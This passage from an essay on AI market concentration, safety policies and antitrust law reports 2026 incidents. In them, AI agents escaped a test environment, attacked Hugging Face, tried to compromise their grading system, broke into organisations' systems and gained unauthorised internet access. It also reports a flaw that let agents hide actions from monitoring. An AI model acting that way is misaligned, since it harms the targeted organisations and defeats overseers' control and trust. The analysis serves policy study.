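Who pays for an accident matters just as much. The owner of an idle reactor loses its own revenue, whereas most of the harm from a bank failure or a polluting car falls on others. Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department over the 737 MAX set aside $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead, so a supplier may pay its customers more than it pays its victims. American nuclear law deals with this partly by making reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents. After a serious accident at any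 reactor, every owner can owe more than $150 million towards the damage for each reactor it owns, which gives each of them a reason to worry about the most careless owner.

AI developers have no such scheme. In Tsoy's model, the developer bears none of the cost of errors directly because it doesn't fully control how businesses deploy its product. Outsiders also have trouble proving what went wrong inside an AI model. After a merger, a developer would still not pay for most harm to the public.

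Keeley's mechanism and the census results depend on profits that are secure for years. Suppose a developer's future profits would be worth $200 billion if it kept its position, and that a shortcut would earn $1 billion but add a 1 percent chance of an accident that ruins the company. The expected loss from the accident is $2 billion, more than the shortcut earns, so the developer declines. If it already expects a 60 percent chance of losing its position to a rival, its future profits are worth only $80 billion, the expected loss falls to $0.8 billion, and it takes the shortcut. The leading developer of AI models changes so often that developers are closer to the second case.

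Investors may still value a leading developer very highly, which gives it a great deal to lose. But much of that value can come from its chance of winning the race, and it gives up some of that value if it slows down. Nineteenth-century banks protected their charters by lending less, whereas an AI developer may believe it has to hurry to protect what it has. The banking evidence therefore supports protection from newcomers more than it supports a market with two or three evenly matched leaders.

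A regulator can provide some of the discipline that a firm protected from competition lacks. In American nuclear power, federal inspectors work permanently at every plant and the regulator can order a reactor to shut down, which probably helps explain why competition in electricity didn't harm safety. Vipra and Korinek report an argument by AI safety researchers that a few developers would be easier to monitor. That seems right at least about the frequency of inspections, since the same inspectors can visit three companies more often than thirty.

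The FAA had few companies to watch, but it still relied on Boeing's own employees for technical judgement. AI regulators would start with the same disadvantage, because much of the expertise is inside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that these companies typically have little incentive to give outside evaluators the access they need. When the American government's export controls took two Anthropic models out of service in June 2026, customers had other models to use. If one developer supplied nearly everyone, the government would have to weigh each suspension against the disruption of stopping much of the economy's AI, and might hesitate as the FAA did after the first crash.

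## Have the leading AI developers held back, and may they agree to?

A few companies already lead AI development. If having few rivals were enough to make a developer patient, these companies' safety policies should show some patience, and so should their response when their AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026.

### Promises with an exception for rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. The company then rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to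 pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* it made little sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the rate of AI progress, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, however, this promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions and wait until it can make the case too.

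Anthropic has made no such promise for when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Its Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by one point on Epoch's index, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead then. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). Its board and the trust that helps govern it must both approve if it goes ahead mainly because its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

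The first commitment is good evidence for one part of the case for concentration, because Anthropic will promise to wait only if it is well ahead. The second resembles the conditional promise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm slows down as long as its rival does. But this commitment depends on strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, and developers keep much of their work secret.

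The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more cautious than the other developer.

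This reasoning applies better to some dangers than to others. If a rival's model already explains how to make a weapon, another model that does so adds fairly little risk. Losing control of a model is different, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model any less dangerous.

These clauses show that both companies expect pressure from rivals, but not that either has given in to it. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising its whole framework in August, so its clause may change.

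### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading their test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and being rewarded for success. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the pause both to this attack and to OpenAI's finding that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking skill.

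Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments that summer, after disclosing in July that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems. In September OpenAI paused training again because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

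| Decision | Trigger | Length | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, slightly longer for its largest planned run | Anthropic paused some training, after its own incidents |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Probably its models' three break-ins | Several weeks | OpenAI had already paused for its own reasons |
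| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | No; Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | Not among the latest models OpenAI listed in November | No sign of it |

Meta also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

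Incidents and worrying test results explain these decisions better than concentration does. The same few companies led the field in the spring, before any of these pauses, but in the summer their agents attacked real targets. A company also has ordinary reasons to stop after such an attack. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of those organisations might have claims against it.

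The pauses also set developers back very little. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, a developer that stopped for 11 days would lose less than half a point. By comparison, Gan's common rule would delay the end of the takeoff period by more than four years. A company's willingness to stop for 11 days is therefore weak evidence that it would let a rival overtake it.

They did improve safety, though. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. Its new monitoring also adds a lasting compute overhead, which Constantin puts at about 20 percent. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, the same chips would do about 17 percent less work other than monitoring.

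OpenAI also kept releasing models. Its *Safety* page lists a report on GPT-6.1 Terra dated 26 October and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted developers to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, but not stop. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, his reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which shortens the time between model generations.

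Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access to its internal systems, much as American bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into computers on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. The limits might also cover how much compute a training run uses, how developers structure it, and how far they use AI to improve AI. The third and hardest step would extend coordination to non-democratic countries, with inspections.

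OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should slow down, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Amodei wanted the American government to mediate the companies' discussions or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting.

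Both could be right, because the first step needs no agreement between rivals. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, have already carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. The Straits Times reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, though the reviewers haven't verified this. Such reviews could also help rivals trust each other, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

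### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, is an obstacle to the second step. Section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including those that fix prices or restrict output without serving a wider joint project. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

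Holland & Knight warn that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. A developer's output includes new and better models, so rivals who agree to delay them are agreeing to supply less. If the court decided that slowing down was the agreement's only purpose, the companies couldn't defend it by proving that it made the world safer. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, DC, had acted illegally by jointly refusing new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court did not weigh whether better pay would have improved the defendants' representation.

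An older case is even closer to the argument about AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence even under the rule of reason. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers could not restrict competition on the ground that competition itself was dangerous. The main argument for an AI slowdown is likewise that competition is dangerous, because developers who compete will cut corners on safety.

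Developers would have a better defence if they could show that the agreement helped competition. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because sports teams have to agree on some rules before they have anything to sell. AI companies could argue that many businesses will buy AI agents only if they trust the whole industry, and that common safety rules would therefore enlarge the market. But this argument is much stronger for safety rules than for a limit on the speed of AI development.

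Each company is still allowed to slow down by itself, even if it does so because it expects its rivals to follow. Publicly promising to do so is riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that the company would stop chasing its rival's customers, but would resume the price war if the rival kept chasing Valassis's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that this was an illegal invitation to collude, although there was no sign that the rival had accepted. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of conditional promise might move two developers from racing to pacing.

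### Safety standards and limits on pace

American law already protects some cooperation on safety. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that register a project are liable only for the actual damage it causes instead of three times as much. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' separate research, such as a limit on its pace.

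Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer is less secure than an exemption. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, such guidance binds only the agency's own enforcement, although courts may find it persuasive, so customers and state governments can still sue. General guidance is scarce. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

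The table gives a rough idea of where different agreements would stand.

| What rivals agree to do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and flaws in their models | Low, as it resembles the sharing of cyber threats |
| Develop safety tests together, while each decides when to release | Fairly low if they don't exchange commercial plans |
| Require models with a certain ability to pass a test before release | Uncertain, because it can delay products and exclude weaker rivals |
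| Limit training compute or agree on release dates | High, because it directly restricts output |

The third and fourth rows can look alike, since both delay new models. Suppose two developers agree that a model must pass a security test before release, and one developer's model passes after three weeks while the other's needs ten. The first can release seven weeks earlier, so it gains an advantage from being good at safety. If they agree instead to wait ten weeks whatever happens, that advantage disappears. A safety standard can still become a limit on pace if the companies make the test so hard that no model passes.

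### The lawsuit and the charge of moat-digging

Within weeks of Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down, reducing the value of the subscriptions. Their evidence includes the chief executives' responses on 12 September and a July statement by senior employees of several developers, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

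The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to support such a claim without facts suggesting that they agreed to it, and posting that someone is right falls short of accepting terms. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which may be hard because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the weeks after the essay. But the potential damages could deter companies from making a real agreement. If 10 million subscribers paying $240 a year each lost 5 percent of the value, the damages would be $120 million, which a court would triple to $360 million.

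Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the leading companies might be trying to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. The department was also considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's job under President Biden, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that "there is no world" in which he would grant one.

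Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that the companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

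The companies have a commercial reason to want a slowdown. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mainly to avoid falling behind one another. If all four halve their spending, each saves $10 billion and none loses customers to the others. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, believes many of the developers' safety fears are genuine, but adds that the developers are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

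That vulnerability also weakens the charge, because a slowdown that binds only the leaders would soon let open-weight competitors catch up. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if regulation also held back everyone else, and Ferguson objected to that combination.

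Supporters of a slowdown can also reply that preventing a catastrophe isn't anticompetitive. In the earlier example based on Choi and colleagues' model, two developers would both do better if neither skipped testing, but each gains by releasing first. An agreement to test would harm customers who want the model sooner, but the benefit to everyone else could be much larger. The economic argument is sound, but the 1978 ruling on the engineers leaves courts little room to count such a benefit, so the argument has a better chance in Congress.

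Lawyers still disagree about how far existing law lets the companies cooperate on safety. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

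### When carmakers agreed not to be cleaner

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a cartel with Daimler that concerned diesel exhaust cleaning, not prices. The three companies had held regular technical meetings on the subject. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. The companies' cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue could make the exhaust cleaner, but required a larger tank or more frequent refills.

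Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also let one another know that none would clean the exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Each could then save money and space without fearing that a competitor would advertise a cleaner car. In 1969 the US Justice Department had similarly accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting that they had done so.

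The Commission accepted that the companies could standardise the tank's filler opening, discuss the quality of AdBlue and develop software for dosing it together, but it punished an agreement that removed the reward for doing better than the legal minimum.

The carmakers agreed to do less for people outside the car, whereas developers who slowed down for safety would be trying to do more for people who aren't their customers. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of agreement apart, because both come out of technical meetings between experts. An agreement that every developer will spend at least four weeks on safety tests still lets any of them do more. If they also agreed not to spend longer or advertise a safer model, they would be doing much the same as the carmakers.

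### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to meet regularly, establish safety standards and accept four layers of checks. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company must track whether its models behave as intended during training and use, particularly on cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works, and independent outside auditors assess it. An independent board committee reads the audits and enforces any fixes.

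The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding". As Gan noted, it also sets no limit on speed. A company can pass all four checks while training its next model as fast as its chips allow. The Accord could work like Gan's minimum for safety spending, which lowered the risk even though developers kept racing. It might delay some releases if a board committee insisted on repairs first, but much depends on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in the audits of industrial plants in Gujarat.

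The promise to meet regularly and set standards could create legal trouble, since the carmakers colluded in meetings about technical questions. The President's approval wouldn't protect the companies. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, members of an oil cartel argued that government officials had known of their plan and approved it. The Court answered that only Congress could have given them immunity.

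Congress could also set the limits itself, which would bind every developer in the country without any agreement between rivals. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Tam reports in *United States* that none had become law by late November. Some states have gone further than Congress. California, for example, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents, which they can do however fast they develop AI.
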